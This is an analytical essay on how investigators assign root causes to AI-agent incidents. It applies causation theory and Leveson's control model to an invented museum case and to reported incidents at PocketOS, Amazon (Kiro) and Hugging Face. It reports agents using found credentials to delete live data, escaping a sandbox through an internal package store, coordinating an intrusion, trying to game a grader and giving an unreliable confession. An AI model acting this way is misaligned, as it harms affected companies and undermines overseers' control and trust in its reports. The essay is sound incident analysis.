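Hitchcock and Knobe argue that when people think about what went wrong, they tend to imagine the abnormal parts of the situation as normal, and that they call something a cause if making it normal would have prevented the problem. "Normal" covers what usually happens, what people ought to do, and how a thing should work. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it leads people to sensible repairs. For example, making the professor follow the rule is a better solution than forbidding the assistant to take a pen.

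To check whether people were only expressing blame, Hitchcock and Knobe wrote a story with nobody in it. A machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. Participants' average agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit was 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The study had 3,422 participants, and the 327 philosophers among them showed the same pattern.

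This explains fairly well why security engineers name the exposed key as the root cause. They assume that attackers are always present, so they consider a readable key abnormal but expect intrusion attempts. A developer who expects its model to stop and report a failed login will also consider the agent's act abnormal. The engineers and the developer can therefore agree on every fact in the log and still name different causes, and this disagreement does not depend on Rasmussen's stop rule.

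If agents often use the keys they find, people may come to regard this as normal and stop calling it a cause, just when it is doing the most damage. The pen experiment is some reassurance, because the professors took pens all the time and people still named the professor as the cause. However, the receptionist had repeatedly emailed the professors to remind them of the rule. An operator that has never told its agent which keys it may use has a weaker case for calling the agent's act abnormal. Exposed keys are also common, but most companies at least have a rule against them.

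*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds this idea to the formal model by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. A condition is then a better cause if the situation that shows its effect is more normal. This could break the five-way tie at the museum, but someone would first have to decide how normal it is for an agent to search for keys or for a booking system to reset a calendar without confirmation. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) warns that a complete ranking may be infeasible when there are many variables. Ranking is also difficult for AI agents because the norms are new and people disagree about them.

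It also doesn't follow that causation itself depends on norms. In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald (2024) accepts that norms affect people's causal judgements but argues that the experiments fit better with an account of causation that leaves norms out. On that view, people who name the exposed key or the agent's act are choosing which of several real causes to mention. That seems the safer reading for a postmortem, and whoever writes it should then explain why they chose the cause they named.

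### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in complex systems, objects to explaining accidents as a chain of events leading to a loss. Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of her 2004 paper, gives two of her reasons. One is that investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain back, as Rasmussen also argued. The other is that the chain model works for accidents in which a part breaks, but not for those in which every part works as designed and the parts interact badly. "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed," Leveson told the trade magazine Control.

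She instead treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe if controls keep its behaviour within certain limits, and after an accident investigators ask why the controls did not. They look at who was supposed to enforce each limit, what information that party received, and what it believed about the system. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), a paper on the MIT site for Leveson's method, adds that managerial and organisational factors matter more as systems grow, and calls for the process industry to change how it handles safety.

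The museum's accident suits this approach because arguably nothing broke. Somebody had made the folder readable, the ticket company's server correctly accepted a valid key, and the agent finished the job it had been given. The limit that mattered was that only people with the museum's authority should reset the calendar, and nobody was enforcing it. The ticket company treated possession of the key as proof of authority. The museum thought the agent's own login limited what it could do, but that stopped being true once the agent could read a folder containing a stronger key. Nobody was watching for the agent's login to fail.

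An investigator who follows Leveson treats the agent's choice as behaviour that somebody should have constrained, through training, the harness or the server, and asks why each of these constraints was missing. The investigator does not have to decide whether the choice broke the causal chain. These are better questions than "which event was the root cause?", but like Cook's list, they do not settle which party should act first.

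The agent's disposition also matters more than a simple reading suggests, because controls rest on assumptions about how the agent will behave. A museum that expects its agent to stop when a login fails will build weaker controls than one that expects it to look for other credentials, so the museum needs to know which kind of agent it has.

### What it means for an agent to choose

To record that an agent "chose" to use a key, an investigator needs a definition of "chose" that evidence can support. Three tests seem reasonable.

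One question is whether the agent identified the access as unauthorised. The evidence could be in its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before acting, or in its behaviour, such as steps to hide what it did. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion looked for evidence of this kind. If the agent mistook the key for part of its normal equipment, clearer labels might have prevented the error. If it noted that it had no permission and went ahead anyway, a different remedy is needed. The absence of such a note proves little, because a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its action.

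The agent must also have had an alternative, such as stopping or asking a person. The museum's agent could have reported that its login did not permit the change. But if an operator's harness provides no way to ask for help and restarts the agent whenever it stops, the agent has almost no alternative, and the harness explains much of what the agent did.

The agent would have acted differently under different instructions or training, so the formal model can treat its disposition as a variable that could have had another value. Knowing which change would have worked also helps show who should fix the disposition. If one added sentence in the instructions is enough to make the agent leave found keys alone, the absence of that sentence is a but-for cause, and the operator can add it. If no instruction works reliably but different training would, the developer has to fix it. Both can be true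 of the same incident. Investigators cannot establish either from the log of a single run, so they need to rerun the agent with different instructions.

This last test is too weak to use alone. Google's Web Accelerator would also have acted differently if its programmers had written it differently, but nobody would say that it chose to delete people's pages. It had no representation of what it was allowed to do, and it could not stop and ask whether a link was safe to follow. Whatever one thinks about machine minds, an agent that passes all three tests differs from the accelerator in ways that affect the remedy.

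### The objection that a program is not a person

Some people will object that this still treats a program as a person. In their view, a model computes likely continuations of text, and saying that it "chose" confuses a product with its user. Another worry is practical: a company whose agent has caused damage might be glad to report that the agent decided to do it, as if a disobedient employee were at fault.

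The worry about excuses is a good reason for careful wording, but Hart and Honoré's rule does not excuse the company, because a model is not a responsible agent. Its choice cannot take responsibility away from the people who trained it, gave it tools and set its task. If anything, evidence that the agent chose gives an investigator more questions to ask those people.

Naming a model's disposition as a cause need not confuse products with persons, because a disposition can be a cause without being blameworthy. Glass breaks partly because it is brittle, and nobody blames the glass. Participants in Hitchcock and Knobe's study readily said that a red wire caused a short circuit. An investigator who writes that a model's tendency to use found keys helped cause a loss is making the same kind of claim, and can test it the same way, by changing the tendency and checking whether the loss still occurs.

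Chockler and Halpern also separate the two ideas in their formal treatment. They define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what somebody believed before acting. To calculate it, one multiplies the degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible by the probability the person gave that situation, then adds up the results. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1, but may have a degree of blame of 0, because he had no idea what would happen.

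Whether a model has beliefs in the sense this formula requires is debatable, but the operator, the developer and the key's owner plainly do. If a developer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that its model's disposition will be decisive in a loss like the museum's, its degree of blame is 0.02 by its own beliefs. Chockler and Halpern point out that a court may care more about what somebody should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning of its well-documented side effects. Once a few such incidents are public, the developer's estimate becomes hard to defend. If it releases the same model again unchanged, the disposition has the same causal role in the next loss, but the developer is more to blame.

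## Deletions and outages in the operator's own systems

PocketOS lost its car-rental customers' records in much the same way as the invented museum. In April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database, which was hosted by the cloud company Railway. A few months earlier, Amazon had an outage after its agent, Kiro, reportedly deleted part of a live system. Kiro is a useful comparison because it had the permissions of the engineer using it, rather than a stray key it had found.

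### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live data.

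If Crane has the order right, the agent decided to delete the volume before it had a token that would let it do so. The museum's agent used its key to finish an assigned job, but nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The PocketOS agent therefore departed from its task when it decided to delete the volume, and again when it used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. It was also wrong about what the volume contained. Crane's post includes the agent's command but not the log of what it did beforehand, so the order of events rests on his account.

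The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but PocketOS's customers had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though reports disagree about the date. Crane's post of 25 April, which calls that day Saturday, puts the deletion on the previous afternoon. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. A news report reproduced there gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, perhaps because he counted from Crane's post.

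The reports also give different times for the recovery, but both can be right because one is counted from the deletion and the other from Railway's contact with Crane. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Shortly afterwards he announced that it had, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the data was back, apparently in full. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

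It is less clear whether the deletion also erased PocketOS's own backups. Crane believed it had, because Railway kept them in the same volume and, according to its documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups. In Railway's fullest account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The recovered data probably came from Railway's own copy, but Abdelwahab does not state whether PocketOS's backups were deleted or only hidden.

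PocketOS may also have been lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer had wiped a live database with a command inside the database and asked for the same recovery. The reply was that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguard covered the deletion of a whole volume. If PocketOS's agent had done the same as that customer, the loss might have been permanent.

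### What each company blamed and changed

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse than Cursor's, because they were built into the service and affected every customer. Railway deleted live data on a single request, its tokens allowed far more than their purpose required, and its backups were deleted along with the original data.

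Crane complained that Cursor advertised protections that didn't work. Its documentation describes guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying a live system, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules. Crane also listed earlier failures. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. These cases support his claim that written instructions do not reliably restrain the agent, but as he describes them, none involved a key that the agent had found.

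Crane ended by making five demands of companies that sell such services. He wanted confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, backups stored elsewhere, published commitments on recovery, and safety measures that do not depend on the model obeying its instructions. He left the model's own responsibility for a later post.

He had much less to say about PocketOS. He wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do, conceding that storing it contributed to the loss. But he announced no change to how PocketOS keeps its keys or to which files its agent can read, and he did not count PocketOS among the causes, either as operator or as credential owner.

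Another Railway customer, sungkhum, asked on the company's forum about better protection for backups, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Someone replied that people should be fine as long as they did not leave a key to their live system in a random file. This reply treats the exposed key as the root cause, which is the conventional explanation and is correct but incomplete. The thread also contains requests for tokens with narrower scopes.

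Railway accepted part of Crane's criticism. Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent had used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route and delayed the deletion of backups too. It also promised to review the screens where customers create tokens, because the easiest choice there had produced a token with access to the whole account.

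The two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, such as staging. But these options limit where a token works, and PocketOS needed to limit what it could do. If the company used this token to manage the web domains of its live service, even a token restricted to one environment would have had to cover the live one, and it might still have permitted the deletion. Railway offers finer permissions, but through a system designed for outside applications. Crane's complaint therefore seems valid on this point, although he overstated it.

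Railway's two accounts also differ on how the agent got access. Cooper told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent found the token on the user's machine, which matches Crane's version. The difference matters because "granted" makes the incident sound like an ordinary case of a customer giving an agent too much access, and leaves out the agent's search for the token.

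Abdelwahab notes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. But he treats this as the normal behaviour of a machine that predicts words, much as security engineers assume there will always be attackers. This makes sense for Railway, which cannot retrain Claude and has to serve customers whose agents will make mistakes. A 48-hour delay protects those customers from a bad decision, whoever makes it, if somebody notices in time.

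He recommends Railway's own connection for agents but overstates its safety. Because it uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on the customer's disk and offers only a fixed set of tools, he concludes that an agent cannot "go rogue". An agent using it can still search the disk for a different token, as PocketOS's agent did, or use a permitted tool for an unintended purpose.

Cursor and Anthropic were best placed to explain why the agent went looking for a token. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. Leib had asked both for comment, and Anthropic had not yet replied when Live Science published *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The incident is therefore only a partial test of Rasmussen's stop rule. Railway fixed what it controlled, as he would expect, but neither of the companies that could change the agent's behaviour had published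 an account that might have named that behaviour as a cause.

The agent's decision is prominent in both published accounts, but the repairs barely address it. The repair that comes closest is a set of "skills" that Railway offers to agents, which explain how its service works and what to check before making a change. An agent that had read them might have realised that the volume held live data, but it might still have used a token that nobody had given it.

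### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain it. The agent answered that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. It said that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation, that it should have asked him first, and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as the agent's own testimony about the safety rules it had broken, and the confession made headlines.

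The agent's confession is weak evidence of its reasons. A language model answers a question about its own past conduct as it answers any other, by producing text that fits the conversation so far. Live Science makes this point and adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. Here the user had just lost his company's database and wanted to know why. Another model given the same log and question would probably write a similar confession without having deleted anything.

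Most of the confession is also a list of things the agent failed to do. An investigator can check these against the log, which is the better source even if they are accurate. The list doesn't explain why the agent chose deletion over asking for help, since statements like "I guessed instead of verifying" only restate the mistake as an apology.

The token does not appear in the confession. An investigator who relied on the confession would conclude that the agent had been careless about volumes, but would not learn why it searched for a token or whether it recognised that this one was not meant for it. Those are the most important facts for deciding whether the root cause was the exposed key or the agent's conduct.

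The agent's claim to have broken every rule is also doubtful. The rule it quotes at length forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent argued that deleting a database was far worse than anything the rule mentioned, and most people would agree that the deletion violated the spirit of the rule. But neither this rule nor the one against guessing, which the agent also quotes, covers what an agent should do with a key it finds. Crane confirmed that the quoted rules were consistent with Cursor's documentation and his project's settings, so this part of the confession has some value.

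Investigators should also check the agent's statement that it thought it was deleting test data. If it is true, a clear label on the live volume might have prevented the loss, even with the token exposed and the agent willing to use it. The reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of what it thought than anything it wrote afterwards. To test whether a label would have helped, investigators could also run the agent many times on a copy of the system with harmless data, labeling the volume as live in half of the runs. The confession is useful for suggesting such an experiment, but it can't replace one.

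### Amazon's outage

The Kiro case involved no exposed key. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system customers use to examine their spending on its services. Four unnamed people familiar with the matter told him that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that Kiro had then determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, which summarised the same report, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem.

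Amazon published a reply the next day attributing the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It described the event as extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, which several employees had confirmed, according to The Decoder. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

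The two accounts of the December outage contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Amazon's statement disputes the importance of the event and the role of AI, but it does not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, which covers the Financial Times report, explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but that it had the permissions of the person operating it, which a human error had made broader than expected. Kiro may well have made a bad choice with permissions that were too broad, in which case the parties disagree only about which of the two to call the cause.

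Neither Amazon nor Rosner-Uddin's sources are neutral. Amazon makes Kiro and ran it on its own system, so it had an interest in finding that the tool was not at fault. Rosner-Uddin reported that the outages had led some employees to doubt the company's push to introduce AI coding assistants, and his sources may have shared those doubts. Amazon wrote a postmortem, but it was internal.

### Whether any tool could have done it

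Amazon mainly argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. This is a good argument that the permission was necessary for the harm, since neither Kiro nor an engineer could have deleted the environment without it. It also shows that AI is not the only possible source of such an outage, which few people would dispute.

Kiro's decision was a but-for cause of the outage, just as the permission was. An engineer with the same permissions who had repaired the environment instead of deleting it would have caused no outage. The argument therefore does not show that Kiro's decision was irrelevant.

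Amazon's argument relies on the word "could", but whether it mattered that an AI agent held the permissions depends on how often others would have made the same choice. Suppose 10,000 tasks run into a similar fault, all with the overly broad role, and engineers would delete the live environment in 5 of them and an agent in 100. Correcting the role would prevent all 100 of the agent's outages, and giving the work to engineers would prevent 95. The role and the agent would each explain most of the damage, so identifying one as a cause would not weaken the case for the other.

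If engineers would also have deleted the environment 100 times, giving them the work would not have prevented any deletions, and Amazon would be right that AI involvement made no difference. These numbers are invented. Amazon could estimate the real ones because it has reviewed its operational failures for more than two decades, but its statement doesn't include this comparison.

Amazon also has a better argument, although it sounds evasive. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". If agents make 40% of the changes to a company's systems, they will be involved in about 40% of its outages even if they are no more dangerous than people. One outage involving Kiro is therefore very weak evidence about whether Kiro is riskier than an engineer.

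Amazon's best reply, which it gave to Engadget, is that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action" and that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. On this view, Amazon already assumed that tools and people would sometimes propose bad changes and had built a process to catch them, so the abnormal event was the failure of that check. Hitchcock and Knobe's account of how people select causes would therefore favour the permissions, as would Leveson's focus on controls. Kiro's proposal also need not have been strange, since deleting and rebuilding an environment is a common repair when it holds nothing important.

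This reply is persuasive about what Amazon should repair first, but broad permissions explain only why the deletion succeeded once Kiro attempted it. They don't by themselves explain why Kiro's default request for authorization failed to prevent it. An engineer might have approved the deletion, in which case a person made the final decision and Amazon's phrase "user error" is fairer than it looks. Or somebody might have switched the request off, or Kiro might have asked for approval of the general task and then chosen the deletion by itself. Amazon did not specify in its public statement which of these happened, and each would need a different repair.

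The comparison with PocketOS makes the agent's decision harder to dismiss. According to published accounts, both agents met a fault during ordinary work and chose to delete something to fix it. PocketOS's agent needed a token it had found to do so, but Kiro did not, so removing every exposed key from company files would have prevented only the PocketOS loss. Two incidents that reached the press can't show how common this behaviour is, and the agents were different products working on different systems. But they do show that an agent can make a similar choice without an exposed key, so the key cannot explain why the PocketOS agent made that choice, though it does explain how the agent was able to act on it.

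### What the new safeguard implies

Amazon added several safeguards after the outage but names only one, mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A company's choice of fix is weak evidence of what caused a failure, but it shows which conditions the company thinks could cause another.

If the misconfigured role had been the only problem, Amazon could have just corrected it, but it added review by a second person. Amazon's wording doesn't make clear what that person reviews. If they review who receives access, the safeguard targets misconfigured roles, which fits Amazon's explanation well. If they review each change before it takes effect, the safeguard catches bad decisions by someone whose permissions are correct. Amazon would then be treating the decision to delete as a cause worth controlling, however its statement described it.

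Even on the second reading, Amazon could fairly answer that a reviewer would catch an engineer's bad decision just as well as Kiro's, so the safeguard implies nothing special about AI. That is correct, but it defends only the claim that agents are no worse than people. Amazon would still have to drop the claim that the outage was only an access problem. Reviewing individual changes would also let Amazon count how often reviewers stop deletions proposed by agents and by engineers, figures that the argument about "any developer tool" lacks.

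## The Hugging Face intrusion as told by three sets of investigators

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is much better documented than the deletion at PocketOS. OpenAI's agents used exposed tokens belonging to several people, and investigators could read what many of the agents wrote before acting.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline later that month. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day, describing what they had learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

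### From a missing file to Hugging Face

In OpenAI's account, an agent first used an exposed token on 13 May, during a training exercise unrelated to hacking. The agent needed a file from a protein database and could not find it. It guessed that the exercise had come from Hugging Face, so it used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the file there. On 26 May, agents on another research project found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. One agent also used a token to set up a relay to the wider internet. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the events of 26 May to the July intrusion.

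The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data stored on the system it is attacking. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible.

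The agents could still reach Artifactory, the internal store from which they fetched software packages. Agents stuck on impossible tasks probed it and found that they could leave messages for one another there. On 8 July, agents also reached the internet through it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

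The agents acquired credentials in this order:

- On 9 July, an agent found a login for another online service in a public archive of pasted text. OpenAI calls the service Organization 1. Agents used the account to store files for the attack.
- On 10 July, an agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. It confirmed that they allowed uploads and posted them on the message board.
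- On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software to obtain credentials for its own systems, and later to run commands on them.
- On 12 and 13 July, agents used further credentials taken from those systems to reach private data and source code.

Wijk and colleagues also describe the 10 July discovery, but they count two working credentials, not 14, and neither report explains the difference.

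Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI did not realise its agents were involved until a week later, when an alert about its own systems led it to files the agents had stored. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the intrusion. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called this his favourite detail of the story.

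### What the tokens opened

The agents found the 14 tokens in public and used them to upload material to Hugging Face under other people's names. The tokens alone did not give them access to the company's servers. To get that access, they uploaded a dataset built to exploit flaws in the software that processes users' data, and used it to steal credentials that Hugging Face had kept secret.

The intrusion seems to have required both the exposed tokens and the flaws. The agents had tried to open their own accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any of them succeed. They might therefore have had no way to upload the dataset without somebody else's token. If the flaws had not existed, the agents could still have misused the users' accounts and perhaps read some restricted datasets, but they would not have controlled Hugging Face's servers.

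However, if any one of the 14 tokens would have been enough, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each exposure a degree of responsibility of only 1/14. Publishing the dataset that contained them all would have a degree of 1 only if the agents could not have found a token elsewhere. They might well have found one, because agents had already found working tokens on two days in May.

The agents were also deliberately looking for tokens. On 9 July the agent that had started the main message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information. It considered asking whether anyone had credentials, then posted about the dataset, and other agents began looking for tokens. Since several agents were searching, stopping the one that found the 14 tokens might only have delayed the discovery.

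### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system drove "end to end". The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used.

According to the security software company Elastic, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that a malicious dataset had abused its own data-processing pipeline. Its timeline of 27 July then identified two ways of attacking that pipeline. *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (Underhill, 2026) also describes the cause as vulnerabilities in the pipeline. Rasmussen's stop rule would lead Hugging Face to the same cause, because it could repair its pipeline but could not retrain OpenAI's model.

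*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions for its timeline. It took them from logs on an outside sandbox that the agents had been using and matched them against its own records. Hugging Face divides the attack into two stages, the first of which took place on other parties' systems. One of these was a testing application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. The application did not require a login, so the agents exploited it without a credential and used it as a base for the attack.

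Records like these are good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, refers to "an autonomous AI agent" that made thousands of small decisions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' messages, found hundreds of agents that assigned one another work and sometimes argued. To Hugging Face, they could look like one very fast intruder. The company had little reason to ask what kind of task the agents were stuck on, and it had no way to find out.

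### OpenAI's lessons for security and for alignment

OpenAI divides its lessons into two chapters. In the security chapter, it treats the agents much as a security team would treat any capable attacker. It advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. It also recommends several independent controls, because agents may find a single misconfiguration even when everything else is configured perfectly. OpenAI's own fixes include stricter limits on network access, stronger isolation for each agent and more monitoring.

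The chapter on alignment is about why the agents behaved as they did. In it, OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned and describes searching its training records for the "root cause". It does not use that phrase for the exposed tokens.

OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program, exploited a weakness in the exercise to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no control for setting one. The agent searched its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. Training rewarded cases like this too. OpenAI also found that such probing became more common over the course of one training run that contributed to the research model.

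This explanation is close to Allspaw's "second story" because it explains why searching for another way in "made sense" to the agents. It is plausible but untested, since OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI also does not say whether the agents that used exposed tokens in May were rewarded for doing so, which would be the most direct evidence that training taught them to use found keys.

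OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That may be true of the intrusion as a whole, but it is less convincing for the use of exposed credentials, which had become a habit, or close to one, before the July test began. While looking for a protein file on 13 May, an agent used a token it had found, and OpenAI mentions no message from another agent that prompted it. Agents used exposed credentials again on 26 May.

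OpenAI can retrain its model, and it named the model's behaviour as a cause, as Rasmussen's account predicts. But Amazon could change Kiro and still blamed a permission, so the ability to retrain can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI also had fewer other causes it could plausibly name, because its agents had attacked another company over several days through several flaws. Few readers would have accepted "user error" or an exposed token as the reason.

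### The June warning and the July repair

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw the agents using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run, and OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

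Artifactory then crashed on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it by using a flaw and the shared login OpenAI had given them. OpenAI took the system offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes the agents had used. When OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board responders had identified on 27 June.

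This repair is unusually good evidence that the shared login was not the whole root cause. OpenAI had removed that credential and closed a known flaw, as a conventional postmortem would recommend, but it had not changed the agents' tendency to look for another way in. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet by a different route and had started a new message board. Two days later they had Hugging Face tokens.

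The repair seems to have been too narrow. After 20 July, OpenAI initially denied these research agents all outside network access and removed Artifactory from their environment. If it had done that on 5 July, the agents probably could not have reached Hugging Face, even if they had still tried to get its data. The failed repair shows that removing one credential was not enough, but not that only retraining would have worked.

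It is harder to say what would have happened if the staff had stopped the run on 27 June. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to later runs, so stopping the June run would have helped only if somebody had then asked why the agents were attacking Artifactory and kept the tests closed until they had an answer.

### What the agents knew

The agents had correct answers before they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail if they did not use the intended flaw, and they had read the paper describing ExploitGym. They concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained any other way. OpenAI was not running that check, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and passed.

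According to Wijk and colleagues, agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about this grader. The researchers had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label their motives, allowing more than one label per agent. It labeled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's report, by contrast, describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding solutions online.

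The difference affects the remedy. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping solutions off the internet. If they were trying to learn how to deceive a grader, hiding the solutions would not have helped much, because the agents already had the flags.

The attack spread quickly. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was out of scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". The researchers found no agent that concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of the test.

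At least one agent saw that another was probably uploading malicious datasets, described this as malicious activity and decided to avoid it. Other agents were less consistent. One had obtained a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and it held back on ethical grounds but kept using its other stolen credentials. Another found a working email account on the outside sandbox and asked the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed, although the agents had broken into the sandbox they were using.

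Almost none of the agents considered telling a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six that thought about raising an alarm, and none that did. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, one agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided this was not its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify. A reporting channel might therefore have helped a few of them, but the agents did not look for one.

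This evidence bears on two of the tests for whether an agent chose to use a key. Many of the agents recognised that they had no permission. They also had alternatives, since they could have stopped or submitted what they had, and at least one refused to take part. Finding out whether different instructions would have changed their behaviour requires experiments, which OpenAI began after the incident.

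Agents also influenced one another. About a quarter of the 100 agents were following an assignment from another agent or had taken on part of a shared task, and about a fifth acted to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, which may explain why they so readily accepted requests from unfamiliar agents. An investigator who read only one agent's log might conclude that it had followed instructions, without noticing that they came from another agent with no authority to give them.

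### How far to trust the outside inquiry

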